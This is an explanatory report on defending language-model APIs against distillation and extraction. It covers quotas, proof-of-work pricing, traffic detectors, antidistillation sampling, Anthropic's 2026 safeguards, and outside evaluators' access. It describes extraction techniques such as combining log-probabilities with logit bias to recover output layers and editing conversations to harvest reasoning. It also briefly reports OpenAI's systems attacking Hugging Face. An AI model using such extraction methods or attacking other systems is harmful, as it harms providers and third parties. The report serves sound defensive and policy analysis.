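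The formula gives no usable quota for a large language model. For a complexity of one billion, the limit would be 100 billion answers even at an error of 0.1, thousands of times the 16 million exchanges Anthropic alleged in February. Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee safety, since a copier who starts with a capable model may need far fewer answers. *OML* also includes a proof that no scheme of its kind is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited queries and computing power.

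Quotas normally apply to each account separately. The accounts in Anthropic's February allegations averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a quota low enough to stop those campaigns would probably have stopped many honest developers too. Identity checks can make extra accounts harder to open. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, because a campaign spread across several services may look unremarkable to each of them.

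### A higher price per answer

A provider can charge more for each answer or require the customer to do more computation to get it. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed making a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each answer. The puzzles get harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model.

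The puzzle comes from HashCash, a system that Bitcoin also uses. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer looks for an ending to add to it. A standard function turns the combined string into a number, which must begin with k zeros in binary. The computer can only find a solution by guessing, which takes 2ᵏ guesses on average. Ten zeros take about 1,000 guesses and 20 take about a million. The server can check a solution with one calculation.

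To set the difficulty of the puzzles, the provider trains a group of models on its own data and has them vote on each query. If 95 out of 100 models answer "dog", the answer reveals little about the training data, but a vote of 52 to 48 reveals more. The provider keeps a running total of how much each customer's queries have revealed, and gives harder puzzles to customers with higher totals.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the system on image classifiers, using four datasets and eight copying methods. Copiers' totals grew up to seven times as fast as those of ordinary users. The puzzles multiplied the computing effort by up to 100 for copiers and by less than two for ordinary users. Both groups still received the model's full, unaltered answers.

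The factor of 100 is the maximum, and it depends on how clearly copiers' queries differ from everyone else's. In the tests, ordinary users sent random examples of the kind of picture the model had learned to recognize. That is realistic for someone sorting house numbers, but the customers of a language model ask about almost anything. The provider must also be able to identify users, because it keeps a running total for each person or account. Applying the same calibration to a large language model would mean training many such models just to hold the vote. Puzzles only use up electricity, whereas the provider would receive the money from a surcharge based on the same running total.

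### A greater chance of catching copiers

One request for a medical explanation or an article summary gives little sign of how the customer will use the answer, so Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, looked at queries in groups of 1,500, which they call traffic windows. Their detector converts each query into a vector with a sentence encoder and compares the new group with earlier, ordinary queries.

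The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It adds the average similarity within the new group to the average similarity within the ordinary group, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If all three averages are 0.8, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0, and the groups look alike. If the average between the groups is only 0.5, the result is 0.6. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing ordinary groups with each other, so it doesn't need examples of copying.

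The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of copying queries with ordinary ones. The copying queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text based on Wikipedia. The ordinary queries included real chatbot conversations, movie reviews and news. The table compares MMD with three other detectors, which the researchers adapted to the same test.

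| Detector | False alarms | Detected when 5% of queries are copying | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD's main advantage is its low rate of false alarms. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries are from typical ones, caught more of the most diluted copying but falsely flagged one in seven ordinary groups.

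Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent can be a nuisance, because a customer who sends 1,500 queries a day produces 365 groups a year and would set off about one false alarm annually. The measured rate is also based on few false alarms. Three test runs, each with 50 ordinary groups for each of the 14 pairings, make 2,100 groups, of which about six would have set off false alarms.

A commercial provider might get worse results than these tests did. The ordinary queries in each test usually came from the same task as the reference queries, whereas a language-model service gets new customers with new kinds of work. The detector measures whether traffic is unusual, and a law firm that starts sending thousands of contracts would be unusual too. The copying queries were also simpler than the targeted coding and reasoning tasks that Anthropic described. When the detector flags mixed traffic, someone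 still has to work out which customers are responsible. But the detector doesn't change any answers, so customers lose nothing until the provider acts on an alarm.

### Why watching queries gives no guarantee

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proved that, under a cryptographic assumption, no detector can be mathematically certain to stop copying for some models. The theorem concerns observational defenses, which try to recognize copying from the distribution of a customer's queries. Karchmer calls a defense complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model.

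The theorem applies to models that a polynomial-size decision tree can represent. (A decision tree reaches its answer through a branching series of simple questions.) No efficient defense for these models can be sound if it also meets a basic form of completeness. In principle, a copier could learn the model from queries that no efficient defense can tell apart from honest ones.

The proof assumes that noisy parity, described in the section on queries, can't be solved by polynomial-time methods or even by some subexponential ones. The difficulty of this problem prevents the defender from detecting the copier. A fast enough method for solving noisy parity would invalidate the proof, but it wouldn't show that a sound defense exists.

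Some of this fits commercial services well, since providers must let honest customers work freely and can run only efficient checks. Decision trees are a less natural fit for a language model, though a model could contain one, for example in hidden rules for approving loans. A provider therefore can't expect a guarantee that covers everything its model might compute. But the theorem does not show that anyone could hide the large-scale collection of coding answers or reasoning, or what hiding it would cost.

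Providers can also check payment details, network addresses and the timing of requests, in addition to the queries themselves. Anthropic used request metadata to attribute the copying campaigns it reported in February. Karchmer's result rules out a general proof of security based on queries alone, but the share of copiers that a provider catches in practice has to be measured.

### Less information per answer

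Withholding log-probabilities, or preventing customers from combining them with logit bias, reduces the information available to every customer. Newer defenses return full text but alter it so that a student model learns less from it. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation.

As the teacher model writes, antidistillation sampling uses a small stand-in student to estimate which tokens would be bad training material. It slightly raises the logits of those tokens, favoring ones that are still plausible continuations. A single setting controls the strength of the effect. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reduced a student's accuracy on school math problems by about 40 percent. It also reduced the teacher's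 own accuracy by about 20 percent, a large loss for customers who only want correct answers.

Accuracy doesn't capture all of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method sometimes made the reasoning switch to another language after an English question, even though the final answer was right. The reasoning would then be much harder to use for customers who read it to check the answer.

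It is also unclear how much protection customers get in return. Most tests have assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on the unaltered replies. Libon and colleagues argue that a test's result depends on how many queries the copier can make, how many different prompts they have and which features the API offers. They found that small, realistic changes to these assumptions could reverse whether antidistillation sampling appeared to work. *The Distillation Game* (2026) also found the method much less effective against a copier who adapts.

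Other methods may last longer. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defense that changes the style of the reasoning and that survived one automated attempt to clean up the text. This is only modest evidence, because researchers in related fields have repeatedly broken defenses that had passed tests against attackers who didn't adapt. Libon and colleagues warn that an overrated defense may be worse than none, because it discourages work on better ones.

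### When the provider suspects the wrong customer

If a provider alters answers only for customers it suspects of copying, it harms few honest customers, but those few can still outnumber the copiers. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are copying its model, and the provider uses MMD to check one group of queries from each customer. At the detection and false-alarm rates measured for MMD, it would catch all 100 copiers but also flag about 300 honest customers, so three out of four suspects would be innocent.

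If the provider refuses an honest customer's request, the customer can complain, rephrase it or go to a competitor. A customer who pays for a subtly altered answer may not know that anything is wrong. They could spend days looking for a fault in their own software, or pass on a worse answer to a client.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with visible and hidden safeguards. When its classifiers detected a request related to distillation, cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. A copier whose requests are detected can train only on the weaker model's answers to them. Those answers may still be useful, since Opus 4.8 was the teacher model in Anthropic's own test of reasoning traces.

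The hidden safeguards instead targeted requests for help with developing advanced language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay by a critic, quotes the document in which Anthropic disclosed them. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, the model's internal states or a small set of weights, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

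The essay acknowledges that a visible notice gives a persistent attacker feedback, which is an argument for secrecy. But it objects that secrecy also hides false positives from honest users, who can't report mistakes they don't know about. Anthropic would therefore lose the complaints that had helped it correct earlier safeguards. Researchers whose work was close to the forbidden subject told the essay's author that they couldn't tell whether it would trigger the safeguards. They were reluctant to use Fable at all, even though the hidden measure was aimed at a tiny share of traffic and may never have affected them.

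Anthropic reversed the policy within days and began routing these requests visibly to Opus 4.8 as well. One reader commenting on the essay said that visible routing came with many more false positives. Another, who was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, said the work was good enough that they would not have known without the notice.

These hidden safeguards were not a defense against distillation, but the same objections apply to the altered answers that the agencies recommend. Subtle alterations may be harder for copiers to notice, but innocent customers may miss them too. A shortened explanation of a correct answer is an inconvenience, while a deliberate error in a medical or financial calculation could hurt people who have nothing to do with distillation.

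### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic described defenses that combine several of these approaches. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the company regards Claude's reasoning as the material copiers want most. The defenses limit access to that reasoning, block attempts to extract it, and make repeated attempts more expensive.

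Claude's API returns reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks". In a longer conversation, the customer's software sends these blocks back with each new request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. Anthropic introduced the check because editing earlier parts of a conversation was a common technique in distillation campaigns.

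The check first applied to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, the group in which Anthropic sees the most abuse, and covered Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. For the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every API account. On several of these models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. This also gives honest customers some privacy, because anyone who obtains a leaked transcript cannot use the reasoning in it.

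Many honest developers also edit conversations. A program that works on a task for hours may add reminders, change its tools partway through, or shorten old messages to save tokens. Developers of such programs may have to rewrite them to use new features that Anthropic offers for these purposes, some of which are still in beta. They can instead let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude then answers without it and may use significantly more tokens. Developers who leave the conversation unchanged can get lower costs and faster replies, because the API can reuse earlier work. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't have to do anything.

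The second measure is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of two stages in safeguards against other kinds of misuse. A classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first classifier can make more mistakes because it doesn't refuse anything.

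The distillation classifier has a reported false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that figure applies to individual requests, a typical developer who sends 10,000 a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked each day. Developers whose work involves Claude's reasoning are probably more likely to trigger the classifier than those who translate menus. The rate also doesn't measure how many extraction attempts the classifier misses.

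The third measure is aimed at accounts that keep trying. Anthropic gives them stricter usage limits, and since September 24 it has resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. If a blocked request costs as much as a successful one, and the classifier blocks a share b of a customer's requests, each successful answer costs that customer 1/(1 − b) times the normal price. A copier with 90 percent of requests blocked therefore pays ten times the normal price per answer, while an honest customer with 0.1 percent blocked pays about 0.1 percent more. The condition on false positives is sensible because this difference depends entirely on the classifier's accuracy, though a customer may still resent paying for Anthropic's mistake.

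Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Copiers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it has lost meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing their traffic. It acknowledges that doing nothing is easiest for a provider.

### What the fall of 90 to 99 percent measures

Anthropic says "early evidence" suggests that distillers now harvest about 90 to 99 percent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a narrower measure, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers," which it reports as 10 to 100 times lower than before. Copiers who had been taking a billion reasoning tokens a month would now get between 10 million and 100 million.

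A count of reasoning tokens leaves out final answers, summaries, grades and Claude's actions when it uses software tools. In Kopiczko and colleagues' study, student models improved greatly without any full reasoning traces, so copiers might keep much of the benefit even if they could no longer extract any reasoning.

A student model that loses 90 percent of its training data may lose less than 90 percent of what it would have learned. Krishna and colleagues' copy of a movie-review classifier was nearly as accurate when trained on a tenth of the answers, but reasoning is much harder to copy, so the loss could be larger. To measure it, Anthropic or someone else would have to train students on the old and new amounts of data and compare them.

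Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. If some copiers have become harder to detect, the new total omits their tokens, and extraction has fallen less than the figures show. The company has good reason to look closely, since it gave up revenue to block this traffic, but outsiders can't check the count. The figure also excludes data that copiers collected earlier, which is still useful to them.

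The measurement covers only Claude. Anthropic warns that copiers can turn to models with weaker protection, and has urged other developers, platforms and companies that run models for customers to build their own defenses. If copiers switch, the number of reasoning tokens taken from Claude could fall by 99 percent while the total taken from all American models hardly changes.

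## What researchers and customers lose when access is narrowed

When a provider withdraws log-probabilities or hides reasoning traces, its model becomes somewhat harder to copy, but honest customers and outside researchers lose information they were using. The size of the loss depends on what they used it for and whether they have a substitute.

### What each kind of access is good for

Log-probabilities show how much probability a model assigned to its answer. A company that sorts invoices with a language model could accept answers with a probability above 95 percent and send the rest to an employee. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 answers with a probability of 95 percent are right. Researchers also need log-probabilities to check calibration. A customer who receives only text can ask the model to estimate its probability of being right,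 which may produce a poor estimate, or repeat the question many times, which multiplies the bill.

Log-probabilities also make evaluations more precise. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. An evaluator who samples one answer per question will get a score of about 70, give or take 4.6 points. The log-probabilities give exactly 70, while sampling would take about 21 answers per question to reduce the uncertainty to 1 point. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this precision can partly make up for a short evaluation period. The advantage is smaller when a model reasons at length first, because the probability of its final answer then depends on the reasoning it happened to produce.

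A customer who needs a one-word label can use logit bias to make the model choose between "approve" and "reject". If the provider removes logit bias, the customer can describe the format in the prompt, check each reply and resend any request whose reply doesn't match. This is a nuisance but workable for most applications.

Customers who use embeddings for search also have a substitute, since free encoders perform about as well as some commercial ones. But vectors from different encoders aren't comparable, so a company that switches has to encode all its documents again.

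Fine-tuning lets customers adapt a model to specialized work, and it lets researchers test whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it. Two models might refuse the same request, but after a little fine-tuning one might answer it well while the other still lacks the knowledge. Ordinary questions may not reveal the difference. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A hidden ability matters most if the provider sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights.

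Reasoning traces help developers find mistakes. If a travel program books the wrong day, the trace may show whether the model misread the request or miscounted the dates. Charnock and colleagues add that traces help evaluators tell a refusal from a lack of ability, and can reveal dangerous reasoning. But traces are limited evidence, since Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how the models reached those decisions. A summary of the trace is often enough for debugging, but it may leave out the step an evaluator is looking for.

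### The argument for deeper access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, found that a lack of access often holds back outside research, but that needs vary greatly between research areas. Someone who studies bias in a model's answers may need only text output from a version that doesn't change, while someone looking for hidden knowledge may need to fine-tune the model or inspect its internal states. Bucknall and Trager suggest "minimal sufficient access", which gives researchers enough to do their work while limiting the spread of dangerous abilities.

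Casper and colleagues go further and argue that auditors can't do a rigorous job with black-box access, which lets them send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. They have several reasons:

- There are far too many possible inputs to test. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, an auditor who never tries that phrase won't find the problem.
- The auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. A refusal might come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and a model that depends on the filter is dangerous without it.
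- A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access means full access to a model's weights, gradients and activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs), along with the ability to fine-tune it. Gradients make the search for harmful inputs much more efficient. Activations can provide evidence that the model's answers can't. For example, an auditor might worry that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but white-box access also lets them check whether the model's internal states distinguish the two groups. If no classifier can use those states to tell the groups apart, the model is unlikely to flatter them differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

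Casper and colleagues' comparison of auditing techniques is a strong argument for giving auditors more than text, but a weaker one for giving every customer log-probabilities. Access to sampling probabilities adds only one technique, a more efficient search for inputs that make the model fail. Most of the other gains require access to gradients or activations, or the ability to fine-tune the model.

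*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box audits. It argues that they are easy to repeat, show how the system behaves in practice, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. But it calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and doesn't settle when auditors need more, so the two papers are largely compatible.

### Can auditors have this access without copying the model?

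The main objection is that auditors would get the same information that someone copying the model wants. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help someone recover parts of a model "or even weights". The three extraction studies they cite, described in earlier sections, support a narrower claim because they recovered only small networks or single layers. But none of them involved full access to a large commercial model's activations and gradients.

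Casper and colleagues reply that the weights can stay on the provider's servers while auditors run their analyses there. Auditors could develop tests on a mock model and have the provider run them on the real one, or work at the provider's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements would bind auditors much as they bind employees, who may be a greater risk because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

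They concede that keeping the weights on the server is not enough, since some combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. They also say that designing a secure and flexible research API is an open problem. Their reply is therefore convincing when a few identified auditors work on site, but less so for a remote service with hundreds of users.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying exactly what that means. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

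| Level | Access to the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Text and full reasoning traces, including from versions without safety training |
| 2 | Also log-probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning and the responses of safety filters |
| 3 | Also activations, gradients, full logits and custom forms of fine-tuning |

They consider the second level "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably handle any that remain. They also note that companies had already offered log-probabilities and fine-tuning. But OpenAI has since begun closing its fine-tuning platform, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log-probabilities. Evaluators may therefore need a special agreement to get access that any paying customer once had.

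### Detecting an unannounced change to a model

To check on a provider, customers sometimes need the same information that exposes its model. Suppose a hospital tests a model on its own notes and approves it. If the provider then changes the model without saying so, the tests may no longer apply. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment have the same problem.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* shows how full outputs could reveal such a change. In the toy model from the first section, three times the logit of "sofa" plus the logit of "moon" always equals twice the logit of "mat". The prompt "The cat sat on the" gives 3 for "mat", 2 for "sofa" and 0 for "moon". If the same prompt later gives 4, 3.5 and −2.5, something has changed, but the rule still holds because 10.5 − 2.5 = 8, so the output layer is probably the same. If it later gives 3, 2.5 and 0, the rule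 fails because 7.5 is not 6, so the output layer must have changed.

Real models follow many such rules at once, and a customer could interpret changes in the same way:

| Logits for the same prompt | Rules | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the output layer unchanged |
| Different | Different | Training that changed the whole model |

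The researchers tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open models with many published versions from partway through training. An output from one version of the smallest model fitted that version's rules, but not those of the versions just before and after it or of any similar model. The researchers did not demonstrate the method on an update to a commercial model. They also suggest using the method to catch a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of its license, though slight fine-tuning could hide this.

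Anyone who finds the rules has recovered the output layer, up to the unknown transformation described earlier. A provider therefore can't let every customer check the rules and also keep that layer secret.

Customers can, however, detect many changes with far less information than they would need to recover the output layer. They can save the 20 log-probabilities an API returns for each of a fixed set of prompts, then request them again later and compare. They would have to allow for small differences between the provider's computers, and they couldn't tell what kind of change had occurred, but they would know to repeat their tests. Comparing text alone is much less sensitive. If the probability of "moon" fell from 3.5 to 3 percent, even 1,000 replies before and after would probably not reveal it. Withdrawing log-probabilities altogether therefore removes an inexpensive way to detect changes.

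### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now get access through private agreements. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the full reasoning traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should work inside companies during development. It pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose too early in development for tests of the final version alone to have caught it.

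Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see this information and publish reasoned conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

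| Evaluator and company | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require certain redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |
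| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, full reasoning traces and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The details about METR come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Those about Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

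Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce takes no payment, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. The announcement doesn't mention log-probabilities, gradients or fine-tuning, so the pilot may fall well short of the white-box audits that Casper and colleagues want. However, the pilot includes internal documents and transcripts that no public API would provide.

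In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program doesn't keep Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

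The right to publish findings matters as much as access. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions, but they have to trust its judgment on much of the evidence.

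### Who is left out

These agreements cover only a few organizations, and METR has one with each company. The published plans focus on severe risks and on whether models behave as intended. An academic who wants to know whether a model is less well calibrated in Swahili than in English, or a journalist testing whether it gives biased advice to tenants, would normally have to use the same API as everyone else.

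Researchers may also face legal risks. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, published by the US government agency NTIA, warns that companies could accuse researchers of breaching contracts, infringing copyright or getting around access controls. Research can also resemble copying, because a large evaluation may involve sending thousands of varied prompts from a new account. A researcher whose account is closed by mistake has no contact at the company who can fix the error.

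Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends legal protection for good-faith research, stable and clearly labeled model versions, and more access through a structured program. It also recommends that governments create a program with an independent mediator. Such a mediator would address a conflict of interest that Casper and colleagues describe, since deeper audits can expose flaws that damage a company's reputation or create legal liability. Even a provider with a real reason to worry about copying may benefit from keeping critics out.

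Researchers without an agreement can work on models whose weights anyone can download. Some of what they learn carries over to commercial models. For example, attacks developed on open models have worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. But researchers can't use an open model to find out whether a particular commercial model is well calibrated, or whether its provider recently changed it.

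## Deciding which access belongs in which tier

A provider that withdraws an output from everyone protects its model at the expense of honest customers. Access tiers offer a compromise: customers who meet certain conditions keep the output, and everyone else does without it. The argument for this compromise has four premises:

- Some outputs lower the cost of copying.
- Putting conditions on those outputs raises a copier's costs more than an honest customer's.
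- The provider can tell copiers from honest customers well enough.
- Copiers can't get the same thing elsewhere.

An output can satisfy some of these and fail others, so the provider has to test the argument separately for each one.

### Which outputs lower the cost of copying

The evidence that access helps someone copy a model is strongest for log-probabilities combined with logit bias, which exposed the output layers of two OpenAI models for $16. Full reasoning traces also help. In Anthropic's test, a student model trained on them scored 8.6 points higher than one trained on summaries. Embeddings make a provider's embedding model cheap to copy, but nobody has shown that they help copy its main language model.

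The evidence on log-probabilities alone is mixed. In theory, they can greatly reduce the number of answers a copier needs. But when researchers added a teacher model's probabilities to the same text, some student models learned noticeably more and others hardly any more. Nobody has published a measurement of extraction through a commercial fine-tuning service.

A copier without these outputs still has the text, which the provider must sell to stay in business. In Nie and colleagues' small experiment, text was enough to pass on nearly all of a teacher's gains. Tiers can only remove the extra help a copier gets from other outputs, so a provider should judge each output by how much it helps a copier who already has the text.

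### Whether conditions cost copiers more

An identity check can be a larger burden, relative to budget, for a small developer than for a copier. Suppose each check takes $50 worth of a customer's time. For a developer who opens one account and spends $200 a year on requests, that adds 25 percent to a year's cost. For a copier who opens 1,000 accounts, the checks add up to $50,000, which is only 1 percent of a $5 million project.

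Extra expense alone will rarely stop a well-funded company from copying a model. A condition for access works better if it requires something scarce, such as a contract with a named institution that would suffer from breaking the terms.

The provider can also limit the harm to honest customers by restricting outputs that few of them need. Not many developers seem to need log-probabilities and logit bias in the same request, although at least one complained when OpenAI separated them. Hiding the model's full reasoning affects more people, but a summary is often enough to find a mistake.

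### Telling copiers from honest customers

Providers have had trouble keeping copiers away from ordinary text. In an April 2026 report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Chinese users and companies had kept their access through resellers and overseas intermediaries after American labs tightened their controls, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. On the shopping site Taobao, the top listings for unauthorized access showed 50,000 transactions. Many of those buyers probably only wanted to use Claude, but a provider can't easily tell which ones planned to copy it. According to Just Security, when Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it reported in February, others replaced them within hours.

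Honest customers can look suspicious because, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, a large company or a benchmarking project may send as many requests as a copying campaign. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended silently altering replies to suspected copiers but telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change. A provider can tell these researchers and evaluators only if it already knows who they are.

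It is easier to keep copiers away from outputs that most customers can do without. A provider can limit full reasoning to people it has good reason to trust, whereas it has to find the copiers among all its customers to keep them away from text. Limiting access this way will shut out many honest people, so it suits an output with few users or a good substitute.

### Whether copiers can go elsewhere

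Extracting a particular model's weights requires access to that model, but someone training a model to write good code can choose from many teacher models, some of them free to download. In Kopiczko and colleagues' test on simulated phone apps, a student model that learned from an open Qwen model improved about two-thirds as much as one that learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

The main weakness in the argument for tiers is that it works better for weights than for behavior. The published attacks on commercial language models have recovered only a single layer of weights, while the accused Chinese companies allegedly wanted behavior. A tier can still protect behavior if the provider's model is clearly better than the alternatives, or if other providers protect theirs as well.

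### One provider's choices

A hypothetical provider sells a language model and a separate embedding model. Its customers include the help-desk company, the calibration researcher and the hospital from the first section, along with a search company and an outside evaluator. The table lists suggested conditions for each kind of access.

Evidence is "strong" if outsiders have demonstrated the risk on a commercial model, "moderate" if the demonstrations used open models or came from the companies themselves, and "weak" if the results are small or conflicting. These grades describe how well established the risk is, so even a risk with strong evidence can be small.

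| Access | What it puts at risk | Evidence | Main legitimate users | Reasonable condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Behavior | Moderate | Nearly everyone | Ordinary account with usage limits and monitoring |
| Text and reasoning summaries | Behavior | Strong | Developers looking for mistakes | Same as for text |
| Text and full reasoning | Behavior | Moderate | Evaluators, developers of complex agents | Named users under contract |
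| Text and a short list of log-probabilities | Behavior, slightly more than text | Weak | Calibration researchers, companies that sort documents, customers checking for model changes | Ordinary account with a daily quota |
| Text and logit bias | Weights (output layer) | Moderate | Developers who need a fixed format | Ordinary account with a limit on biased requests |
| Log-probabilities that respond to logit bias | Weights (output layer) | Strong | A few researchers and developers | Evaluators under contract |
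| Embeddings from a separate model | Behavior of the embedding model | Strong | Search companies | Ordinary account |
| Fine-tuning | Safeguards; risk of copying unknown | None on copying | Hospitals and other specialized users, safety researchers | Verified organization, with checks on the data and the tuned model |
| Fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Unknown | None | Evaluators | Named users under contract until someone measures the risk |

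Log-probabilities are the most debatable entry. The provider could reasonably require verification for them, because logits made a clear difference in Sumit and colleagues' experiment. However, that experiment tested full logits and one unusual behavior, and a short list of log-probabilities also helps customers detect unannounced changes to a model. A daily quota would let the researcher and the help-desk company check a sample of answers while making it slow to collect millions.

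This choice is safe only if the log-probabilities ignore any logit bias, the change OpenAI made in 2024. Otherwise the provider would be selling the combination that exposed OpenAI's output layers, even if it listed the two features separately.

The provider gives summaries to everyone, even though they make good training material, because many developers would otherwise have no way to see why an agent failed. Full reasoning would help developers somewhat more, but it would also help copiers, and the evaluator can get it by contract. The main comparisons of how much summaries and full reasoning help copiers come from Anthropic and OpenAI. If independent tests found only a small difference, the provider should offer full reasoning more widely.

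The search company can use embeddings with an ordinary account because copying the embedding model produces only an encoder, which can't write answers. The hospital has to verify its identity before fine-tuning a model because training can weaken safeguards, not because anyone has shown that it makes copying easier.

### Gates that providers use

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organizations in April 2025. According to Business Standard, verification requires a government-issued ID from a supported country, and not every organization is eligible. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, so anyone who wanted to verify 100 organizations in that time would need IDs from 100 people.

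OpenAI says on its help page that some models, features and programs require a separate review or approval in addition to verification, and that approval for one product does not necessarily activate another. These separate approvals are closer to access tiers than OpenAI's usage tiers are.

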